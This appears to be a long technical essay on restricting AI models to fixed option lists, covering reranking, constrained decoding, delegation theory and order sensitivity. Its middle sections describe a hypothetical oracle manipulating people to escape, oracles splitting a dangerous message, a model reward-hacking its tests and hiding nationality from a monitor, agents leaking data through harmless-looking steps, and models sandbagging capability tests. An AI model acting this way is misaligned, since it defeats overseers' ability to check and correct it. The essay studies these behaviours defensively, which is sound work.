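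In the pointwise method, the model judges each option alone and code sorts the scores, so no option can go missing. *DiffuRank* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer 1 for relevant or 0 for irrelevant and uses p(1) / [p(1) + p(0)] as the score. This formula ignores the probability of every other token, so a household with probabilities of 0.06 for 1 and 0.02 for 0 gets the same score, 0.75, as one with 0.6 and 0.2. The scores also have to be comparable across calls, which is hard to ensure when the model never sees two households together.

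Pairwise methods have the model compare options two at a time. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) gives a common scoring rule, in which an option gets one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. Comparing every pair of n options takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the model, so doubling the length of a waiting list roughly quadruples the number of calls. The answers may also be inconsistent. If the model ranks household A above B, B above C and C above A, each has one win and the three are tied.

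In the setwise method, the model picks the best option from a small group. A call with four options eliminates three, so finding the best of 100 takes 33 calls, compared with 99 if each call has two options. Finding the second and third best takes more calls.

Listwise methods show the model many options at once and ask for the whole order. If the list is too long for one prompt, the software can use the sliding window from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*. With 100 passages, the model first orders the last 20. The window then moves up ten places at a time, and the model orders the 20 passages in each new window until it reaches the top, which takes nine calls in total. An option near the bottom can rise to first place, but an option that starts in first place appears only in the final window, so it cannot fall below twentieth. Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *RankLLM*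 that one pass brings only the best ten to the front, and that a full sort would take ten passes. One pass is enough for a recruiter who reads ten applications, but a housing office that also cares who is fortieth would need more.

When a model writes its ranking as text and leaves out some options, software usually adds them at the end in their original order. This completes the ranking, but the positions of the added options don't reflect the model's judgement. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, warn that this repair may reinforce the list's initial order. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' software stores every prompt and reply, so a developer can at least find the malformed replies.

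Constrained decoding can prevent the error instead. After the model writes B, the software removes B from the permitted identifiers, so the next can only be A, C or D. A faster method, called FIRST, stops at the first identifier. As Qiao and colleagues describe it, the method sorts all the identifiers by the model's scores at that point. No option can be left out, but the scores are for first place, so using them for the lower places assumes that the options most likely to come first are also the best choices for second and below.

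Liu and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem because they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in several positions at once and may give two of them the same identifier. The invented figures below show the probability of each option at each rank.

| Rank | refund | replace | escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2nd | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 3rd | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

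Taking the most probable option for each rank would put "refund" both first and second and leave out "replace". One of Liu and colleagues' methods assigns options in order of probability, starting with the highest, and skips any rank or option already taken. On a single pass through this table, it puts "escalate" third and then "refund" first, which leaves "replace" in second place with a probability of only 0.12. The product of the three probabilities is 0.036. In the full method, the model can revise its less certain positions over several steps.

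Their other method treats the table as an assignment problem, giving each cell a value of −log p and finding the arrangement with the lowest total that uses each rank and each option once. Here that arrangement is replace, refund, escalate, whose probabilities multiply to 0.13. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best arrangement without trying every order, and 20 options have more than two quintillion orders. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on eight search collections, using a score out of 100 that rewards relevant passages near the top. Without extra training, the same diffusion model averaged 46.0 with ordinary listwise decoding, 48.8 with the first method and 49.3 with the assignment method. Forcing a valid order therefore didn't harm its ranking and probably improved it, although an ordinary language model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, scored higher,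 at 50.9.

### Does forcing the format cost accuracy?

The current debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which reported that strict formats can hurt models on reasoning tasks but help them on classification. It suggested that strict formats help because they narrow the possible answers. Choosing a parcel remedy resembles classification, but some cases also require reasoning, so the shop could see either effect.

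Later work separated two possible causes of the harm: asking for a format in the prompt, and constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the model can write. Lee and colleagues tested each step on their six openly available models. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking tokens lowered it by about 1.6 more. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the harm to the prompt. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained writing.

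They also prove that blocking cannot make a correct answer less probable, as long as that answer is permitted and the model's reasoning stays the same. Blocking divides the answer's original probability by the product of the Z values along its path, none of which exceeds one. In the "repair" example, "escalate" rises from 0.04 to 0.08, but "refund" rises from 0.009 to 0.45, so if "escalate" is right, the shop will still usually get the wrong remedy. The proof compares blocking with letting the model answer off the list, not with the best way of choosing from the list. If the right remedy isn't on the list, blocking guarantees a wrong answer.

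Nguyen and colleagues found the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, when the software blocked invalid answers as well as bad formatting. In one task, it allowed only four-letter answers. An option list is a very strict rule of this kind, so the finding is encouraging, but they tested it mainly on word puzzles and arithmetic.

Even in Lee and colleagues' tests, though, blocking sometimes caused much of the loss. It raised the average loss of one small model, Olmo 3 7B, from 3.5 points to 6.7, while Nemotron 3 Nano lost slightly less with blocking than without it. The largest loss came from enforcing the XML format on GPT-5.4 nano. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. This problem didn't occur with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model's structured output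 mainly on JSON. The effect of blocking evidently varies with the model and the format, so a developer can't use an average to predict it.

The amount of structure also affects accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could write freely and 51% when it had to produce valid JSON, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With a long description of required fields in the prompt, it solved 34%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are especially at risk because a rigid format can take up much of their limited capacity. They may then return a wrong answer in valid form, which a format check can't detect.

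Most of these tests concern worked solutions, but two of Lee and colleagues' tasks were multiple-choice. On graduate-level science questions with four options, only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant effect. On logic puzzles with two to six options, 28 did, and in 26 of them the format made the model worse. The puzzles require many steps of deduction, and the format often shortened the model's reasoning. So the main danger for a system that chooses from a list may be the lost reasoning rather than the list itself.

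The remedy is to let the model reason first and constrain only its final answer. When Lee and colleagues had a model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in a single reply: the model writes freely until a trigger token switches on the constraint. All the final answers had a valid format, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens, not counting the reasoning. The shop's software would have to keep that reasoning away from the programs that act on the answer, because the third rule lets only an identifier through.

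Neither a letter read-out on its own nor a decision model leaves room for written reasoning. Allahyar and colleagues try to make up for this when training GLiDE. One of its teacher models reasons in writing before it answers, and GLiDE learns to reproduce the resulting probabilities without the text. This moves the computation for reasoning from each decision to the training stage, but GLiDE cannot work through an unfamiliar case in writing.

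## How much influence does the model keep?

A model that can return only "refund", "replace", "escalate" or "ask for more information" still determines what happens to the customer. A developer can measure this influence by counting the possible outputs or by working out how much harm the worst one could do. The number of outputs can be a poor guide to that harm.

### Counting the possible outputs

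A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A ranking carries at most log₂ n! bits, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is the number of possible orders. For the shop's four remedies, that means 2 bits for a choice and 4.6 for a ranking. With ten options, the form of the output matters much more:

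| What the model returns | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from ten options | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A ranking of the ten | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| Ten two-decimal probabilities that add up to one | about 4.3 trillion | 42 bits |
| Ten independent scores from 0.00 to 0.99 | 10²⁰ | 66 bits |
| Twenty ten-way choices in a row | 10²⁰ | 66 bits |

An agent that picks one of ten actions twenty times can therefore take as many different sequences of actions as there are ways to fill in ten separate scores. A ranking of ten options can carry more information than one freely written token, which carries up to 18 bits when the vocabulary has 248,000 tokens, as in GLiDE's base model.

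All these figures are maximums. If the model answers "refund" 95% of the time, "replace" 3% and the other two remedies 1% each, its choices carry about 0.35 bits on average. The software can also discard information. A full ranking of 100 job applicants could carry 525 bits, as much as 29 tokens of free text and in principle enough for a hidden sentence. If the software shows the recruiter only the top ten, in alphabetical order, the maximum falls to 44 bits.

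### The worst listed option

A single decision can lose at most the difference in value between the best and worst options listed for that case. Suppose an honest customer should get a replacement lamp. In this invented example, a refund would cost the shop €5 more than a replacement, escalating would cost €8 more, and asking for more information would cost €12 more because she would lose patience and shop elsewhere. The model can therefore lose the shop at most €12. Adding "close the customer's account", which would cost €600 in future orders, raises the information ceiling only from 2 to 2.3 bits but raises the possible loss to €600. Cutting the list to "replace" and "close the account" lowers the ceiling to one bit, but the possible loss remains €600.

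The gap also varies by case, so the bound for the whole system depends on the case where a listed option would do the most damage. The bound doesn't cover losses from leaving a remedy off the list, because those come from whoever wrote the list.

The maximum cost grows with the number of decisions. At up to €12 per parcel, 10,000 parcels could cost €120,000. A hundred employees would probably make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, but a single model can make the same mistake every time.

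A model that reads the state can also do more damage than one that picks at random from the same list. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows this with only two options, treating a patient or not. In its example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient correctly scores +1, treating one wrongly scores −1 and not treating scores 0, so a clinic with no further information treats nobody. An AI system then receives one attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how common the need for treatment is in each group.

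Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. With an accurate report, the clinic scores 0.4 per patient. A misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with the clinic's, could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the clinic's records. The clinic then treats the larger group, which is 60% of its patients. None of them need treatment, so it scores −0.6 per patient.

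Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit what the system can distinguish. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates only 1% of all patients from the rest, a false report can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. A report that most of the other 99% need treatment would contradict the clinic's own figure. The protection weakens when the clinic is less sure what to do without help. If half of all patients need treatment, a false report can get either the 1% or the 99% treated. This suggests that the shop could withhold parts of the state from the model or let it decide only some of the cases, neither of which the option list does.

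### An oracle with a list of safe answers

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) quotes an earlier proposal by Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg to restrict an oracle's answers further, for example to "yes" and "no". In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke turned that idea into a formal design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*.

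Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, acts to maximise its reward, and gets the highest possible reward if it escapes from human control. At least one of the things it could write would eventually persuade or trick people into releasing it, so an oracle that can write anything will write that. They argue that a design that is safe in this hardest case will also be safe in easier ones, but they don't claim that real systems are like this.

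The low-bandwidth oracle can answer only from a list that its designers know, or strongly suspect, contains no dangerous message. It still has the same aims, but it can no longer give the answer that would serve them. Designers who want to allow more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that. That estimate is much harder to defend than a review of a list of four remedies.

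Removing the dangerous answer doesn't give the oracle a reason to pick a useful one, so the design also needs a reward. Suppose the list names companies, and the question is which one's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest:

reward = (number of companies − final rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1)

With five companies, choosing the week's best performer earns 1, the third-best 0.5 and the worst 0.

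### When the answer changes the outcome

The share-picking reward has a flaw if investors can see the oracle's answer. Say that companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle named none of them, and that naming a company adds two percentage points to its rise because investors buy it. Naming A makes it rise by 7%. Naming B makes it rise by 6%, which beats A's 5%, so B is also a right answer. The oracle earns the full reward either way and can choose between A and B for reasons nobody intended.

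If naming a company adds only half a point, B reaches 4.5% and still loses to A. The oracle's answer then affects the prices but not which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a question *top answer preserving*, and write the condition as

argmax E[R(o′) | the oracle gives no answer] = argmax E[R(o′)]

where R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, E is the expected value, and argmax means the answer that makes this value largest. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

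Their companion design, the *counterfactual oracle*, avoids the problem by hiding some of its answers from everyone and rewarding only those. In a small experiment, they trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been otherwise plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6, while a prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public predictions stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

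Some decisions also reveal only how the chosen option turns out. If a funder backs the research project that the oracle recommends, it never sees how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding a second project at random and basing the oracle's reward on how much better the recommended one does. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants has the same problem, since it can't see how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job.

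### Safe steps that add up to harm

The low-bandwidth design is safe only if the oracle's reward for each answer does not depend on what happens after later questions. Otherwise, the oracle has an incentive to give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

Using several oracles doesn't avoid this. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but the question needs a 10-bit answer, which has 1,024 possibilities. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each picks from 32 safe messages, but the combined message is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024, which nobody has checked. The method works if the designers can verify the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the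 message gets them released.

Training experiments support the concern about rewards that span several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, taught the model to write valid tests that were trivial to pass, so it received a high reward for poor programs. The model wrote better programs when each step received only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later.

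In another of their experiments, the model rewrote a loan application and then accepted or rejected it. The applicant's nationality helped to predict repayment, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the text and use it in the decision. Restricting the second step to two answers did not prevent this, because the model had already passed the information through the rewritten text.

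Farquhar and colleagues also prove that their method removes the training incentive to influence later states and rewards. The method cannot remove a bad incentive within a single step, and a model may still pursue a longer plan for some other reason. The method may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. An agent trained on the success of a whole task doesn't meet Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition, even if it picks every step from a list.

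Steps can also add up to harm without any plan. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. A check on each step may approve all three, although together they leak the data. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks and recorded 357 runs:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs labelled as violations |
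|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Debugging code | 67 | 3% |

The highest figures are probably too high, because the labels were based mainly on which tools and files the agent used and didn't reflect whether an email had been properly cleaned of private data. The comparison of monitors is still informative. On 72 test runs, a monitor that tracked the agent's accumulated access caught 94.7% of the labelled violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, the rate of harm from sequences of individually plausible actions averaged 21.0% across models and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%.

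Neither test restricted the agent to a fixed list, and free-text actions give an agent more ways to cause harm. But options that pass review separately can still be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that can choose "read customer file" and then "email the supplier" could leak customer data. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion possible sequences, too many for people to review one by one. The software can instead shorten the list as the agent acts, for example by removing every option that sends data outside the company once the agent has read a customer's file.

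### What economists know about restricting choices

A company faces a similar problem when it lets a manager choose an investment. The manager knows more than head office but may favour larger projects. Economists call head office the *principal*, the manager the *agent* and the question of which choices to allow the *delegation problem*. It assumes that the principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states it in one line, which in simplified notation is:

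choose the permitted set D to maximise E[u_P(y*(θ), θ)], where y*(θ) is the option in D that maximises u_A(y, θ)

Here θ is the state, which only the agent observes; y is the decision; and u_P and u_A measure how good a decision is for the principal and the agent. A larger D lets the agent use more of what it knows but also lets its bias affect the decision more.

Bengt Holmström posed the problem in the 1970s and solved an important case. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), he assumed that every state in a range is equally likely, that losses grow with the square of the error, and that the agent's preferred decision always differs from the principal's by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the best set of decisions to permit is an unbroken interval. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended this result to more general conditions and found that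 an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same model to AI systems. If states run from 0 to 1 and the system always aims too high by b, where b is at most one half, the best upper limit on its decisions is 1 − b. In the shop example, if fair refunds are spread evenly between €0 and €100 and the language model always prefers to pay €25 too much, the best cap is €75.

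| Rule | Fair refund below €50 | Fair refund above €50 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | €25 too much | €25 too much | 625 |
| Cap of €75 | €25 too much | from €25 too much to €25 too little | 417 |
| Always pay €50 | up to €50 too much | up to €50 too little | 833 |

The cap affects only claims that deserve more than €50, because the model would pay more than €75 on those. Their average fair refund is €75, so that is the best single amount to pay for them. The shop can no longer use the model to tell a €60 claim from a €95 one, but the cap cuts the average squared error by a third. Paying a fixed €50 on every claim removes the model's bias but does worse than letting the model set refunds without a cap, because it also discards the model's information about each claim.

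A cap helps more when the bias is larger. In this model, the best cap removes 4b/3 of the error, where b is the bias in hundreds of euros. That is 13% for a bias of €10 and 67% for a bias of €50. At €50, the best cap is also €50, and the language model no longer has any real choice. When an agent makes several decisions, linking them can work better than capping each one. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a principal can allow a more extreme action on one matter in exchange for a more moderate one on another. For the shop, this might mean a daily refund budget.

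These gains are averages. The cap leaves the largest error in the example unchanged at €25. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for a principal who doesn't know how likely each state is and wants to limit the worst expected loss. If the bias is at most half the range, no fixed permitted set beats complete freedom. If it is larger, the best fixed set contains a single option. Choosing the permitted set at random does better. With a bias of half the range, allowing one low action a third of the time and a range of higher ones otherwise reduces the worst expected loss by a quarter. Choosing at random might be acceptable to a shop but would be hard for a housing office to justify.

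Options such as "replace" and "escalate" have no natural order, unlike refund amounts. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) studies lists of separate options where the principal knows how strongly the agent leans towards each. In one example, every option has the same small chance of being valuable, but the agent's leanings outweigh any difference in value, so it always picks its favourite. With four options that are each good a quarter of the time, a perfect chooser would find a good one in 68% of cases, while the biased agent gets one in 25%. Shortening the list doesn't help, because the agent then picks its favourite among those that remain.

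If the leanings are weaker, the principal can set a cutoff and remove every option towards which the agent leans more strongly than that. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that the best such cutoff achieves at least a third of the value that the best possible list would, provided the options' values are independent and the agent has no outside alternative of uncertain value. To use a cutoff, the shop would have to measure the model's leanings.

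A principal may even benefit from forbidding a good option. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers illustrate this with company mergers in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2008). Suppose merger X would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 2, while merger Y would raise profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 4. Y is better overall, with a total gain of 9 rather than 8, but a company allowed to choose either will propose X. If the regulator blocks every merger that harms consumers, the company will propose Y. But if X is the only merger available, the same rule forgoes a gain of 8. The shop could likewise remove an acceptable remedy that the model chooses too often, but that remedy would then be unavailable in the cases where it is best.

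Restricting the options doesn't always help. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models an expert who must first gather information, and shows that leaving every option available is always among the best policies in that setting. Removing an option would make the expert investigate more, but the principal would lose more when the missing option turned out to be right.

### Does a short list make a model safe?

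The best argument for a short list is that its protection doesn't depend on the model. If the shop can tolerate both "refund" and "replace" in every case, even the most intelligent and hostile model can do no more than pick the worse option each time. A person can review both options in advance, which would be impossible for every paragraph a model might write. A narrow task also doesn't require the model's aims to be as well aligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that handing over particular kinds of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the system's knowledge or reach brings enough benefit, but that handing over every kind requires near-perfect alignment.

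The case against is that an output's length has little to do with how dangerous it is. A single yes/no answer can approve a harmful treatment, and a series of them can carry any message. The reviewer also has to foresee what each option would do in future cases and after any earlier choices the model has made. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned system as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety. The low-bandwidth design partly addresses that objection, but only for questions where the designers can vouch for every answer and settle each reward before the next question.

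The second argument answers the claim as stated better than the first. In the first, the safety comes from using options the shop can tolerate, and a long list of those would be just as safe for a single decision. A short list mainly makes the review easier. It may not improve the choices of a strongly biased model, as Khodabakhsh and colleagues' example shows. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) reaches a similar result for agents whose preferences don't depend on the case. If the permitted set is an interval, these agents' choices reveal nothing about what they know. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle would be such an agent if it aimed only to escape, so it needs a reward for good answers as well as a list of safe ones.

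A developer could start with a short list and lengthen it for models that do well in tests. Bergemann and colleagues examine this for a model that can hide some of its capability but cannot exaggerate it. If more capable models are less biased, the developer can give them more freedom and do as well as if she had known their capability and bias from the start. If more capable models are more biased, she would want to give them less freedom, so a capable model could gain by deliberately failing the test. Testing then doesn't help her, and she does best to set one limit for all models.

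## Does the ranking depend on how the list is presented?

The shop's four remedies are usually listed in an order that nobody chose for a reason. It may come from a database or from the order in which a developer typed the options. If the model picks "replace" when the list starts with it and "refund" when the same list is reversed, what the customer gets depends on an arbitrary order.

A model has *order invariance* if listing the same options in a different order doesn't change its result. Researchers measure how far a model falls short of this with the *flip rate*, the share of its answers that change when they shuffle the options.

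What else is on the list can matter too. The *choice axiom*, which R. Duncan Luce set out in a 1959 book on individual choice, requires that adding an option leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose the shop starts with two remedies and then adds store credit (the figures are invented):

| Option | Before | After, if the axiom holds | After, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
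| refund | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| store credit | not listed | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Store credit gets a probability of 0.17 whether or not the axiom holds. If it holds, that share comes from the other two options in proportion to their probabilities, so "replace" stays 1.5 times as probable as "refund". If it fails, adding store credit can reverse the order of the other two. A customer who would have received a replacement lamp then gets a refund, even though store credit wasn't ranked first.

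The *steering rate* is the share of decisions in which adding an irrelevant option can switch the answer from one original option to another. It is a worst-case measure, because the tester tries several irrelevant options and counts the decision if any of them causes a switch. It matters most where outsiders can add options, for instance by adding a tool to the library an agent chooses from.

### What the two properties require

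Luce proved that the choice axiom permits only one kind of rule. Take "refund" as a reference and give it a weight of 1. Give every other option a weight equal to its odds against "refund" in a list of just those two. In the example, "replace" gets 1.5 and store credit gets 0.5. The axiom keeps both odds the same in the three-option list, so "replace" must be three times as probable as store credit there, and also in any other list that contains them both. One set of weights v therefore fixes the odds of every pair in every list. Since the probabilities must add up to one,

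p(a | list) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all options b on the list)

which gives 1.5/3, 1/3 and 0.5/3 for the three remedies. The converse is easier. If the probabilities have this form, the odds of a against b are v(a)/v(b), and the rest of the list has dropped out. The theorem assumes that every option has some positive probability.

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, add order invariance to this result. If the order cannot matter either, the weight of an option can't depend on its place in the list. Writing s for the logarithm of v turns the formula into a softmax:

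p(a | state, question, list) = exp(s(a)) / (sum of exp(s(b)) over all options b on the list)

Both properties hold in every case only if each score s depends on nothing but the state, the question and the option being scored. A letter read-out doesn't meet this condition, because the network predicts the letter from a prompt that contains the whole list. GLiDE doesn't meet it either, because its layers were altered to let the options influence one another. Such a model may still behave consistently on many questions, but only if it has learned to ignore some of its input.

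### How often a shuffle changes the answer

Teng and colleagues tested this on 2,521 questions from five test sets. In one, the model picks which of 20 intentions lies behind a message to a bank, and in another, which of 20 topics a newsgroup post belongs to. The other three mix tasks such as picking a tool or an element on a web page, with 2 to 10 options. They used two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, with a letter read-out. Shuffling the options once changed 20.0% of Qwen's answers and 11.9% of Gemma's. After training on 9,100 decisions, with the options in a fresh random order each time, the rates fell to 7.4% and 7.1%. Two more passes through the training data lowered both only to about 6%.

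The letters are only part of the cause. When Teng and colleagues left the options in place and reassigned the letters, 14.0% of the untrained Qwen's answers changed. When they reordered the options but kept the same letter with each one, 22.7% changed. Replacing letters such as "A" with labels such as "refund" would therefore not solve the problem.

Commercial decision models do somewhat better. Teng and colleagues measured a flip rate of 4.7% for Jev 1.13 and 7.6% for Inception's Mercury Decide. Some of those flips are noise, since neither service always gives the same answer to the same request. Simply repeating a request changed 1.3% of Jev's answers and 0.7% of Mercury Decide's.

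These averages combine questions with quite different flip rates. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) gave the untrained Qwen model the bank messages with 2 to 20 options, and the flip rate rose with the number of options, from 4.7% to 17.0%. They also had the model judge each option alone, which gives a measure of certainty that the order cannot affect. Shuffling the options changed more than a third of the answers when this measure was below 0.8 for the best option, and 7% when it was at least 0.999. The letter read-out gave its answer an average probability of at least 93% in both groups, so a cutoff based on that probability would have missed most of the order-sensitive cases.

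Overall accuracy doesn't show how many answers change when the options are reordered, because gains and losses cancel out. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave two versions of Jev 1,700 exam questions with the options in eight different orders. Accuracy varied by less than two percentage points. But when they reversed the options for Jev 1.14, 113 right answers became wrong, 120 wrong answers became right, and 176 changed from one wrong option to another. Of the questions Jev first answered correctly, it got between 27.0% and 27.8% wrong at least once across the eight orders. With the options in the same order all eight times, it got about 9% wrong at least once.

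The order of the options affected some general language models less than it affected Jev. Of 487 questions that Jev and six such models all got right at first, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98% correctly in all eight orders, compared with about 85% for Jev. Two of the other five models did no better than Jev, and one of those two did much worse. Building a model to choose from lists evidently doesn't prevent their order from affecting its answers.

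Full rankings also depend on the order of the input, which matters more to a housing office than to a shop. Qiao and colleagues placed the one relevant passage at each of 20 positions in the input and found that existing search reranking models did worse when it came late. They then trained a model on lists in which every passage appeared equally often at different positions, and gave extra weight to changes in position that the original model rarely made. Shuffling the input cut the average score of the earlier FIRST method from 51.6 to 49.8 out of 100, but cut the new model's score only from 52.4 to 52.0. The new model did slightly worse than an older one when the relevant passage was already among the first three, so the older model had been benefiting from a good initial order.

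### What one more option does to Jev

Jev's makers don't publish its architecture, so outsiders can only test the choice axiom by adding options and checking whether the odds between the original ones change. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju did this with 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13 in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026). Before the first measured call, they registered their hypotheses and decision rules and froze their test items and analysis code, which left them little room to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

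They used 2,500 texts, which were messages to a bank, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. For each text, they first offered Jev only the right label and its strongest wrong rival. Then they added a third label, in all six possible orders. It could be unrelated to the subject, drawn at random from the same set, similar to the right label, similar to the wrong one, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. The outcome was the change in the log-odds:

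shift = ln[p(right) / p(wrong)] with the added label − ln[p(right) / p(wrong)] without it

Under the choice axiom, adding a label to the list does not change the log-odds between two labels already on it. Rajput and colleagues focused on 647 contested texts, where both labels had at least a 5% chance, and repeated their calls to subtract the noise. In the two main sets, the typical shift in log-odds (the root mean square) ranged from 0.20 for an unrelated label to 0.52 for a paraphrase. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.63 or 0.76. Even adding a news topic to a list of banking requests shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. On the banking messages, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when the call was simply repeated.

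Longer lists distorted the odds more. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to about 1 with 255. A shift of 1 turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. The shifting probabilities may matter more to the shop than the lost accuracy, because a cutoff of 0.9 tuned on four remedies may let through a different share of errors once the shop adds a fifth.

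The padding shifted Jev's odds away from the right label, but this doesn't hold for every model. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) ran a similar test on Laya, a small open decision model, with lists of 2 to 35 options. Each time the list doubled in length, the log-odds of the right option over a fixed rival rose by between 0.24 and 2.07. Another language model wrote and labelled the test messages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real ones. The results of both studies contradict the choice axiom, but a developer can't predict the direction of the distortion without testing the model they are using.

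Rajput and colleagues also found a way around the problem: a developer can ask a separate yes/no question about each option. Jev answers each question almost independently of the others, since adding up to 128 other questions to the same call changed the average probability by less than 0.001. With this method, the ratios between the yes-probabilities barely changed when they added options. But picking the option with the highest yes-probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking an ordinary choice question, and with 128 options it was right 69% of the time instead of 85%.

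### Sorting the list and averaging over orders

The simplest remedy is to sort the options alphabetically before the model reads them. Every listing of the same options then produces the same prompt, so the flip rate is zero. The model's answers still depend on position. When Teng and colleagues sorted from Z to A, 7.2% of one trained model's answers changed and 8.5% of the other's. Sorting also doesn't help the model satisfy the choice axiom, because a new option moves every option after it down one place.

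Sorting the list can make position bias worse when the options are people. If a model favours early positions and the software sorts job applicants by surname, an applicant called Abbott gets the advantage every time she applies. A random order would spread the advantage among applicants, although each result would still depend partly on luck.

Software can remove the dependence on order by running the model on every possible order and averaging the results. This is practical for four remedies, which have 24 orders, but 20 options have far too many. Developers therefore often use only the rotations of the list. For options A, B and C, those are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each option appears in each position once. But a list that arrives as ACB has the rotations ACB, CBA and BAC, which are the other three orders. The average can differ between the two sets, so the initial order still has some influence.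 In Huang and colleagues' tests on the two untrained models, averaging over rotations cut the flip rate from 18.6% to 9.3%.

Averaging over orders also takes much more compute, since with 20 options the model has to read 20 lists of 20. The gain in accuracy tends to be small. Khan and colleagues averaged over ten random orders and gained at most 2.2 percentage points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Even an average over every order wouldn't satisfy the choice axiom, because each run still scores an option in the presence of the others.

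Huang and colleagues' own method, *Runoff*, gets full order invariance for less. It has two steps:

1. The model judges each option alone, with a yes/no question. The software turns the answers into probabilities and keeps the top options until they hold at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three.
2. The software ranks these finalists by their first-round scores, runs the model on every rotation of that ranking, and averages the results.

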